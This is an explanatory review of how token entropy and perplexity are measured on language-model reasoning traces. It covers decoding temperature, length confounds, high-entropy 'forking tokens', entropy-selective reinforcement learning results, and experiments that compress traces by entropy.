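# Token entropy and perplexity as signs of overconfident or exploratory reasoning in language models

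## How token entropy and perplexity are measured on a reasoning trace

Token entropy and perplexity both measure how concentrated a language model's predictions are as it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely that probability is spread at a single position. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens in the text. Entropy comes from information theory, and perplexity comes from speech recognition research in the 1970s.

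Token entropy and perplexity have drawn new interest because current models write long reasoning traces, often thousands of tokens, before or alongside the final answer. Researchers compute both measures on these traces to flag answers that are probably wrong or to see how training has changed a model. Much of this work contrasts exploratory generation, which keeps several continuations probable at points where the choice matters, with overconfident generation, which puts more probability on one continuation than its correctness warrants.

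Low token entropy has many possible causes. Entropy falls almost to zero when a model finishes a long word, copies an equation from the line above, or states a conclusion that its working supports. It also falls almost to zero when a model repeats the same paragraph many times, and it can do so when the model states a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the entropy was measured, which varies between papers more than their shared terms suggest.

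### From scores to a written token

At each position the model outputs one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the total. A setting called temperature, written T, divides the logits beforehand:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

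Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, while lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, which is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches 0. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a truncation rule has removed the unlikely ones. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Newer rules such as min-p set the cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token. The remaining tokens form the candidate set, and their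 probabilities are rescaled proportionally to add up to 1. In the three-token example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.8 both keep the first two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22.

### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

The token entropy at position t is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution there:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that maximum is 11.9 nats. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to picture because it acts as an effective number of choices. If k tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, exp(H) equals k. In work on reinforcement learning, the same idea is called the branching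 factor.

Entropy is a property of a position in the trace, not of the token chosen there. In *ARES*, which presents a training method for models that reason over images and text, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that the same token can appear at two positions with quite different entropies. For example, "so" may be the only sensible next word in one sentence and one of a dozen in another.

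Surprisal, by contrast, depends on the token actually written. It is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, −ln p(y(t)), where y(t) is the token at position t. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp( (1/N) Σ −ln p(y(t)) )

The minimum perplexity is 1, which means that every generated token had probability 1. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting models against harmful fine-tuning, distinguishes perplexity, which concerns only the sampled tokens, from entropy, which concerns the whole distribution they were sampled from.

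The table below shows the difference for the three-token example. The last column gives the perplexity of a long text generated with the decoding rule on the left and always scored at temperature 1, assuming every position has the example's distribution.

| Decoding rule | Probabilities when drawing | Entropy when drawing (nats) | Effective choices | Perplexity scored at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
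| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.907, 0.074, 0.019 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | 1.02 | 2.76 | 2.98 |

(That 1.43 turns up twice is a coincidence of rounding.)

In the greedy row, decoding always takes the token with probability 0.7, so every surprisal is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and the perplexity is exp(0.357) = 1.43. But the model's distribution p at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats, or 2.23 effective choices. Perplexity and effective choices match only in the temperature-1 row. If the sampler draws tokens from p, the average surprisal under p weights each −ln p(v) by p(v), and that weighted sum is the definition of entropy. If the sampler draws from some other distribution q, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of q plus a penalty for the mismatch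 between q and p. The two measures therefore agree only on average, and only for text sampled from the same distribution that scores it.

Under greedy decoding, the surprisal of the chosen token never exceeds the entropy at that step, because the most likely token has the smallest surprisal and entropy is the average surprisal over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Low perplexity on greedy or low-temperature output therefore partly reflects the decoding rule, and is weak evidence that the model concentrated its probability on one continuation.

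On real traces, one measure can rise while the other falls. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested how well various statistics separate wrong responses from right ones, using nine open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and sampling at temperature 0.5. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.74 for mean entropy but 0.33 for perplexity, so wrong answers tended to have higher entropy and lower perplexity. Temperature alone cannot explain this reversal, because Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.72 on the same problems at the same temperature.

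### Scoring a finished trace

A program can record entropies while the model writes, but the usual method is to score the trace afterwards.

1. Generate the trace, and save the token identifiers together with the exact prompt. Saving only the text is risky, since splitting it into tokens a second time can give different tokens.
2. Feed the prompt and the whole trace back to the model as a single input. At every position the network outputs a distribution for the next token given everything before it, so one forward pass yields the distributions for the entire trace. This is teacher forcing: the input at each position is the token in the finished text, whatever the model might otherwise have drawn.
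3. At each position, compute the entropy over the full vocabulary and the surprisal of the token that comes next. The output at position t − 1 scores token t, and an error of one place here ruins everything downstream.
4. Drop the prompt positions, and mark where the working ends and the final answer begins.
5. Keep the whole sequence of entropies and surprisals before computing any summary.

Because each distribution depends only on the tokens before it, teacher forcing recovers the distributions the model computed while generating the trace, apart from small numerical differences between programs. The main difficulty is memory, since a 30,000-token trace with a vocabulary of 150,000 produces 4.5 billion logits, or 18 gigabytes at four bytes each. In practice, one processes the trace in chunks and discards each chunk's logits after computing the entropy and surprisal.

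### Choices that change the number

Temperature can affect both how a trace is generated and how it is scored, and papers do not always separate the two. Chen and colleagues apply the decoding temperature before computing entropy, while Feng and colleagues define entropy without a temperature. If the decoder runs at 0.5, the three-token position has an entropy of 0.35 nats under the first definition and 0.80 under the second. Both are valid, because scoring at the decoding temperature describes the process that drew the tokens, while scoring at temperature 1 describes the model. But comparing two runs decoded at different temperatures means little unless both are scored at the same temperature.

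The temperature used to generate the trace also matters, because it changes the text. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran Phi-3.5-mini on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark at four temperatures, with three random seeds each. The AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.63–0.66 at temperature 0.3 to 0.71–0.74 at temperature 1, while the AUROC of the 10th percentile of entropy stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all four temperatures.

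Truncation has its largest effect where entropy is low. If one token has probability 0.96 and the only alternative has 0.04, the entropy is 0.17 nats. A top-p rule at 0.95 removes the alternative, and the entropy drops to 0. Measuring after truncation will therefore show many more "certain" tokens than measuring before it, in the same trace. Some decoders also apply repetition penalties to the logits, which shifts the result too. This is a serious problem for studying loops, because the penalty acts on the repeated tokens being studied.

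Many programming interfaces return only the top few log-probabilities at each step, typically up to 20. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro sum −p ln p over those tokens. This sum can never exceed the true entropy, because every missing term is positive or zero, and with 20 tokens it cannot exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats. To check the effect of the missing tokens, they recomputed everything for Phi-3.5-mini over the full vocabulary. The AUROCs typically changed by about 0.002. Skewness and kurtosis, two measures of a distribution's shape, changed by up to 0.03.

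That is reassuring for ranking responses, which is all AUROC measures, but not for counting tokens with near-zero entropy. Suppose the leading token has probability 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 150,000 others. The full entropy is about 0.02 nats, but a sum over the top 20 tokens gives about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01 nats, only the top-20 sum would count the token as near-zero. An even spread is the worst case, and real tails are less flat, but the share of near-zero tokens computed from 20 log-probabilities is still an upper estimate.

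A trace's perplexity depends on which model scores it. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) took traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and computed their perplexity under two small models: a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and ProRL, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. On questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, that neither small model solved, the Sonnet traces had a perplexity of 8.76 under the base model and 14.91 under ProRL. The DeepSeek-R1 traces had 1.82 and 2.20. Low values for DeepSeek-R1 are to be expected, because the base model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. All four numbers measure how well the scoring model predicts the text, not how certain Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 was while writing it.

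The mean entropy of a set of traces depends on how they are averaged. Wu and colleagues average the entropies within each trace and then average over traces, so every trace counts equally. Pooling all tokens instead gives long traces more weight. For example, if one trace has 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and another has 20,000 tokens with a mean of 0.1 nats, their method gives 0.30 nats and pooling gives 0.12 nats.

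### Reducing thousands of values to a few

A long trace yields thousands of token entropies, and most papers report only their mean, which can't distinguish some very different traces. For example, three traces of 1,000 tokens each can all have a mean entropy of 0.30 nats. In trace A, every position has an entropy of 0.30 nats. In trace B, 150 evenly spaced positions have 2.0 nats and the other 850 have zero. Trace C has the same values as B, but all the high ones are at the beginning.

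| Summary | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Near-zero share (below 0.01) | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Mean over 8-token windows | always 0.30 | 0.25 or 0.50 | falls from 2.0 to 0 |
| Longest near-zero run | none | 6 tokens | 850 tokens |

If the tokens came from temperature-1 sampling, all three traces would have an expected mean surprisal of 0.30 and so a perplexity of about 1.35. In A, the model always has a mild preference among a few tokens. B alternates between positions with more than seven effective options and stretches where the next token is effectively determined. One would expect this pattern from exploratory reasoning in ordinary prose, where the high-entropy positions are forking tokens from which the reasoning could continue in different directions.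 C starts the same way, but then has 850 tokens in a row that are effectively determined, which might be a loop or a long copied table.

The near-zero share separates A from B and C, but no summary that ignores order can separate B from C. That requires a statistic that keeps track of position, such as one based on windows or runs.

The threshold for the near-zero share is strict. An entropy of 0.01 nats means the leading token has about 99.87 percent of the probability if one other token has the rest, and more if several tokens share it.

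The best summary of token entropy depends on the model and the task. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared 17 summaries and found that none was reliably best. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, the 10th percentile had an AUROC of 0.82, the maximum 0.80 and the mean 0.73. The 10th percentile describes the most certain tokens in a response, and it was lower in correct responses, so on this evidence very low entropy was associated with correct answers. For the same model on GSM8K, the mean and the percentiles performed almost equally well. The study used small models and limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is too short to show many of the failures that occur in long traces.

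Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that averaging token entropies discards information. They compared the token entropies of faithful and fabricated answers in 80 experiments, covering ten models on eight question-answering datasets. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 experiments. After subtracting the means, they found that the distributions differed in all 80, which they take as evidence that the distribution's shape carries information beyond the mean.

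It is odd that removing a difference produced more significant results, and the subtraction may be part of the reason. If both groups have many tokens at zero and their means differ, subtracting each group's mean shifts those zeros to a different value in each group, and the test detects a gap that was not there before. The effects were also small, with a median distance of 0.10 between the two cumulative distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.

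The proposed score is still a sensible compromise. It ranks an answer's mean and maximum token entropy against the distribution of token entropies from faithful answers, then takes the geometric mean of the two ranks. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.685, compared with 0.668 for perplexity.

### Windows and steps

Window entropy is the average entropy of w consecutive tokens, starting at position t. Chen and colleagues introduced it in ARES because single-token entropy is noisy. Punctuation and function words often have high entropy for reasons unrelated to the argument, while a "but" or "however" that reverses the reasoning can have very low entropy. The researchers tested both measures as detectors of reasoning-critical tokens, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Window entropy beat single-token entropy, most clearly at high thresholds. Windows of 4 to 8 tokens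 did best, and windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal with low-entropy tokens.

The strength of this evidence depends on how reasoning-critical tokens are defined. Chen and colleagues describe a definition based on a word list, for which a GPT model sorted candidate tokens into relevant ones, such as "but", "therefore" and "thus", and irrelevant ones, such as digits and single letters. Such a list treats a word as relevant wherever it occurs, although Chen and colleagues themselves describe entropy as a property of the position. If the F1 comparison used the same labels, it shows that windows are better at finding connectives, but not that the reasoning could have gone differently at those positions. One could test this by resampling the continuation from each flagged position and checking whether the outcome changes.

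Averaging entropy over a window can hide a fork where the model is uncertain about one decisive word but not about the words that follow. One position at 2.0 nats followed by seven at zero has an 8-token window mean of 0.25, the same as eight positions at 0.25 each. Single-token entropy is therefore a better guide to isolated forks, while window means are useful for finding stretches of sustained uncertainty. Windows are also better for detecting loops, because a long run of windows near zero is much less likely to occur by chance than a few near-zero tokens.

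The per-step mean works the same way but takes its boundaries from the text, usually at blank lines. This helps because each number then refers to something a person can read and judge. But steps vary in length, so a single forking token with an entropy of 2.0 nats raises the mean of a 10-token step by 0.2 nats and that of a 100-token step by only 0.02.

### The length of the trace as a confound

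Some of entropy's apparent power to predict wrong answers comes from response length. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results for gpt-oss-20b on MATH, mean surprisal had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, while summed surprisal had 0.91. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so nearly all of its predictive power must come from length, because wrong responses were longer. Summed entropy was among the strongest statistics for most of their models, presumably also in part because of length.

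Other measurements confirm that trace length alone is a strong signal of whether an answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, with results pooled across three models, although the distributions overlapped substantially. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length separated right from wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. The average was similar for models with and without reasoning training, at 0.87 and 0.88 respectively. However, fitting the signal on one benchmark and applying it to another lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.22 in every model.

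Difficulty is the obvious common cause of longer traces and more errors. The ARES analysis supports this reading. Chen and colleagues grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, then compared correct and incorrect responses within each group. Correct responses were shorter and had fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but were longer and had more on hard problems. The overall relation between entropy and correctness could therefore be almost anything, depending on the mix of easy and hard problems. Their derivation also predicts that length grows roughly in proportion to the number of high-entropy tokens, so a count of these tokens is partly a measure of length.

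The length of a trace can also affect its mean entropy. If a trace of 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.30 nats continues with 9,000 tokens of repetition at zero entropy, its mean falls to 0.03 nats and the exponential of the mean drops from 1.35 to 1.03, while the sum stays at 300 nats. *U-Space* tested a related effect by keeping the question and answer fixed and lengthening the reasoning between them with text that should not have changed the model's certainty. The uncertainty estimates still changed, some in opposite directions, which the paper attributes to the different ways they aggregate over tokens.

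Length does not explain all of entropy's predictive power. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also predicted the scores that an AI judge gave to answers in real chat conversations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correlation with the judge's average score per category was 0.91 for the entropy profile and 0.13 for length alone. Adding length to the profile improved no model's correlation by more than 0.05. Summed entropy, a strong predictor on mathematics, did poorly on these conversations for Phi-3.5-mini.

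Studies of a model's confidence in its answer also find only a loose connection with trace length. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), blocking certain phrases that express confidence made traces much shorter, but average confidence hardly varied with length. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that vision-language models become more confident when they reason before answering, but that longer traces are associated with lower confidence. If length itself inflated confidence, the correlation would be positive.

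A paper that presents entropy as a sign of error should report the AUROC of trace length alongside that of entropy, and compare traces of similar length on problems of similar difficulty, but many papers do neither.

### What users of closed models can still obtain

The measurements described so far require access to the model's token distributions. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model by running it themselves, but access has narrowed for commercial models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro say that most model-serving interfaces expose top log-probabilities, and Villani and colleagues could still use them in 2026 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models that answer without a separate reasoning phase.

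According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log-probabilities. The November 17 entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lists no change to either restriction. The restriction on log-probabilities is older than these models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though one user did get some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so the surest way to find out whether a model returns log-probabilities is to send a request. The raw trace is also unavailable. Users can request a summary of the reasoning, but it consists of different tokens, so scoring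 it would not measure the entropy or perplexity of the trace.

If a closed model's traces are readable, a second model can score them, as Wu and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4. This gives the trace's perplexity under the second model, but not the token entropy of the model that wrote the trace.

Repeated sampling does not require access to token probabilities. One asks the same question N times, records the share f of responses that reach each distinct final answer, and computes the answer entropy, −Σ f ln f. If 24 of 32 responses agree on one answer and the other 8 on another, the answer entropy is 0.56 nats. This measures disagreement between complete attempts, but it requires N generations instead of one and does not show where in a trace the attempts diverged. When the provider fixes the temperature, the user also cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from the sampling settings.

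## The entropy of a million tokens from Qwen3-8B

Judging whether a trace's entropy is abnormal requires a baseline from normal traces. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, published one in June 2025 in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They ran the model in thinking mode, in which it writes a long reasoning trace before its answer, and sampled at temperature 1. They computed the entropy over the full vocabulary for more than a million tokens.

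About 50.6 percent of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which the study used as its threshold for high entropy. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so a token can count as high-entropy with slightly less uncertainty than a coin toss.

### Which tokens lie at each end

For each token that occurred more than 100 times, Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of the positions where it appeared. The 100 tokens with the highest averages were mostly connectives and words that set up an argument. They included "wait", "however" and "unless", which mark a contrast or a change of direction, "thus", "since" and "because", and mathematical openers such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The 100 with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of source code and parts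 of mathematical expressions.

The researchers call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens. The low-entropy tokens mostly finish something that the text has already begun.

A histogram of token entropies from ordinary reasoning therefore has a tall peak at zero, and that peak alone is not evidence of a problem. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, a normal 20,000-token trace would have about 10,000 tokens below 0.01 nats. Repetition loops also produce near-zero entropy, but detecting one from the share of near-zero tokens requires knowing the usual share for the same model, task and temperature. The measured share of about half comes from one model on competition mathematics, and it would be higher if entropy were computed after applying a lower temperature.

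The same pattern appears in wrong answers. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, compares a correct and an incorrect response, with each token colored by its entropy. In both, high-entropy tokens tend to fall at possible decision points, and low-entropy tokens tend to continue a path already chosen. Some of the low-entropy tokens are overconfident hallucinations, and their entropy doesn't distinguish them from routine tokens. Two examples can't show how common such hallucinations are.

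### What the average leaves out

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample from other models. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, they collected 45.9 million tokens on seven datasets from three Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

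Half of the Qwen3-8B tokens have entropy below 0.01 nats, so together they add at most 0.005 nats to the mean. The top 20 percent have at least 0.672 nats each, so they add at least 0.2 × 0.672 = 0.134 nats. The lower half therefore supplies less than 4 percent of the total entropy.

A trace's mean entropy therefore mostly measures how many high-entropy tokens it has and how high they are. Guan and colleagues use it that way, as a "soft count" of transition words such as "wait" and "but". They divide the mean entropy of the most recent tokens by the mean of the whole trace so far, and they stop the reasoning when the ratio exceeds a set limit, because they take a burst of transition words as a sign that the model is wandering. In their example, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a small mistake while checking the result, and then gets stuck in a series of "Wait" sentences.

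The mean therefore changes little when the entropies of the near-zero tokens change. If all of them fell to exactly zero, the mean would drop by at most 0.005 nats. These tokens affect the mean mainly through their number, since a larger share of them lowers it.

### Separate temperatures for forks and other tokens

The high entropy of connectives doesn't establish that the uncertainty is useful, so Wang and colleagues tested this by decoding with two temperatures. They used one at positions where the entropy was above 0.672 nats and the other at all remaining positions. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1, and measured the average score on the two AIME sets.

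Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy far more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at those positions improved accuracy, but raising it elsewhere gave much worse results and could turn the output into nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that forking tokens benefit from more entropy than they naturally have.

Part of this asymmetry follows from how temperature works. Suppose the leading token at a settled position has a probability of 0.999 and one wrong token has 0.001. Temperature 2 raises the wrong token's probability to about 0.031, so a thousand such positions would produce about 31 wrong tokens instead of one. With a real vocabulary the increase can be much larger, because thousands of unlikely tokens gain probability together. At a fork, the same temperature changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45, which hardly matters if both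 continuations are sensible.

Low temperatures have the opposite effect. At temperature 0.5, a slip that would occur once in a thousand draws at the settled position almost never occurs, and the split at the fork shifts from 60–40 to 69–31. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder nearly always takes the more likely branch.

We would expect any text with many settled positions to turn into nonsense at high temperature, so we learn little about forks from that result. It is more interesting that a higher temperature at the high-entropy positions improved the answers, because extra randomness could easily have made them worse. But this result is for the top fifth of positions as a group, and it doesn't show that most of them are forks.

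### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The study's main experiment applies the same division to RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Wang and colleagues used a version called DAPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question and an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it determined the outcome or only finished a word.

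Wang and colleagues made one change to DAPO, keeping only the updates for the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They trained three Qwen3 base models, which had not yet had any reasoning training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared the results with ordinary DAPO, using 16 responses per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Updates from | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean of six benchmarks |
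|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all tokens | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | all tokens | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | all tokens | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 |

The gains grow with model size. They are negligible for the 8B model, since 1.25 points on AIME 2024 is only six more correct answers out of 480. The 32B model gains 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. It also beat its fully trained counterpart on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although the training data was mainly mathematical.

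In the reverse experiment, training the 8B model on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy made performance much worse. The 8B model performed about equally well when trained on the top 10, 20 or 50 percent, and the larger models did only slightly worse with 10 percent than with 20.

Discarding most tokens does little harm because most tokens with near-zero entropy contribute almost nothing to training. The size of an update depends on how the log-probability of the written token changes with the logits. For that token's own logit, the derivative is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so if p is 0.999, the derivative is 0.001. The exceptions are the rare cases when the sampler draws an unlikely token.

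That explains why the smaller set does no harm, but not why it helps. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration, since the average entropy during training stayed higher with the top 20 percent than with 10, 50 or 100 percent. The 8B model also had this extra entropy but gained almost nothing from it, which they put down to its limited capacity.

Responses also grew longer on AIME 2024, from an average of about 9,600 tokens to 12,200 for the 32B model and from about 6,900 to 9,500 for the 8B model. The larger models may have gained partly because their responses were longer, though the small model's result suggests that length alone isn't enough. When the researchers raised the 32B model's length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose again, from 63.5 to 68.1.

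The results also come almost entirely from one model family. Llama-3.1-8B got only about 1 percent of the training problems right under DAPO, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. Training on the top 20 percent still worked better, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers call this evidence less convincing.

RLVR left the locations of the high-entropy tokens largely unchanged. Wang and colleagues took responses from the trained 14B model and scored the same text with the base model and several training checkpoints. They marked the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy under each model. The base and final models shared 86.67 percent of these positions, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. In this run, training mostly changed the entropy at positions where it was already high, although other runs lose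 much of their entropy.

Some of that overlap must come from the text itself, because any competent model will have lower entropy when finishing a half-written word than when starting a sentence. Scoring the same responses with an unrelated model would show how much of the 86.67 percent is specific to the base model and its descendant.

### Most high-entropy tokens are not plans

The name "forking token" suggests a choice between lines of reasoning, but most high-entropy tokens don't seem to mark one. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, a different group (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified planning tokens by their function instead of their entropy. They extracted phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions, such as variants of "let's try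 a different approach". Any token inside such a phrase counts as a planning token.

More than half of these planning tokens had high entropy, defined here as the top 30 percent, but fewer than 10 percent of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues think many of the others reflect different ways to word a sentence or arrange a calculation that don't affect the overall approach.

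The 10 percent figure needs careful interpretation because planning tokens are rare. If fewer than 10 percent of the highest-entropy 30 percent of tokens are planning tokens, those make up under 3 percent of the whole trace, and all planning tokens make up under 6 percent. So even a detector that found every planning token would be wrong about more than 80 percent of the tokens it flagged if it had to flag 30 percent of the trace. The phrase list is deliberately incomplete, so it misses some planning tokens, but the missing phrases would have to outnumber the listed ones several times before most high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

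Their training results are consistent with the view that only some uncertainty matters. Giving planning tokens extra credit raised the AIME 2025 score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 65.1 percent, from 60.0 percent with GRPO, the algorithm DAPO is based on. Rewarding entropy at every token lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark to 57.4 percent, from 77.6 percent with GRPO alone. Neither comparison includes training on the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy, so they don't show whether it is better to select tokens by phrase or by entropy.

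*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of a false fork. A model may split its probability between "company" and "company's", which produces high entropy even though the sentence will mean the same thing either way. The paper therefore uses entropy only to find candidate forks. At each candidate position, it substitutes a different token, lets the model continue, and checks whether the substitution affects what follows. This requires many extra generations, but it directly tests whether the position is a fork.

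Some real forks don't help the model reach the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, took MATH-500 traces from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output and divided them at clusters of high-entropy tokens, where words such as "maybe", "wait" and "check" were common. When they removed the last segment of each trace and had the model answer from the remainder, they saved 26.8 percent of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy went from 92.8 to 92.6 percent. Removing the last four segments saved 67.4 percent but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The model had usually solved the problem before the final fork, so that fork mostly led to more checking.

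*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined traces in which a model spontaneously changes its approach partway through. These shifts did not reliably improve accuracy, even among the fifth of traces with the highest entropy.

### Entropy as a guide to what a trace contains

If high-entropy tokens steer the reasoning and low-entropy tokens only fill it in, a model should still reach the answer when the low-entropy part of its trace is deleted. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 80 percent of the low-entropy steps from 50 traces without losing accuracy. However, Huang, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that discarding high-entropy tokens could improve accuracy.

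*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) reviews this literature and finds no consensus on what entropy captures. It also notes that most of these papers never compared their method with random deletion. The study made that comparison with six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. It kept a fixed share of each trace's sentences, in their original order, and made the model answer immediately from what was left.

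Selecting sentences by entropy generally worked no better than selecting them at random. On AIME 2025, keeping the highest-entropy sentences was worse than random for all six models. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences was about as good as random for four models and clearly worse for the other two. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, keeping the lowest-entropy sentences was worse than random for five of the six.

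At the level of individual tokens rather than sentences, keeping the low-entropy ones did beat random selection for most models, but only in mathematics. The reason was numbers, which tend to have low entropy in mathematical traces and carry much of the content. To separate the two properties, the compression study restored each retained token's original internal activations, which can hold information from the surrounding text. On AIME 2025, the models then reached 90 percent of their full accuracy with only 9 percent of the trace when the retained tokens were numbers. They needed 22 percent with low-entropy tokens, 32 percent with random tokens, and 70 percent with low-entropy tokens that excluded numbers.

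A digit has near-zero entropy when the preceding text determines it, for example when the model copies a result or does easy arithmetic. Near-zero tokens in mathematics therefore include intermediate results that the answer depends on, as well as trivial word endings. The study attributes the low entropy of numbers to the small set of digits, but that can't be the whole explanation, since an even choice among ten digits has an entropy of 2.3 nats, far above the threshold for a forking token.

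These experiments are weaker evidence against the idea of forking tokens. A word such as "however" can change everything that comes after it and still be useless to a reader who sees only that word. Deletion tests measure how much information a token carries once the trace is finished, whereas the two-temperature experiment concerns the model's choice of tokens while writing it. The deletion tests do rule out using entropy as a general measure of a token's importance.

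### Whether to explore or be careful at uncertain steps

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge to Wang and colleagues' advice on decoding. They argue that high uncertainty in reasoning often means the model lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. If so, more randomness only makes a mistake more likely, and the decoder should be greedier there. They measure uncertainty by the probability of the most likely token, which they call confidence, instead of by entropy.

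Their first piece of evidence comes from scoring reference solutions with teacher forcing. At each position, they recorded the model's confidence and the rank it gave the reference token. When confidence was low, even the model's first choice seldom matched the reference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the method counts only one token as correct. If four continuations are equally good and the model gives each a probability of 25 percent, its first choice will match the reference a quarter of the time, although it has made no error.

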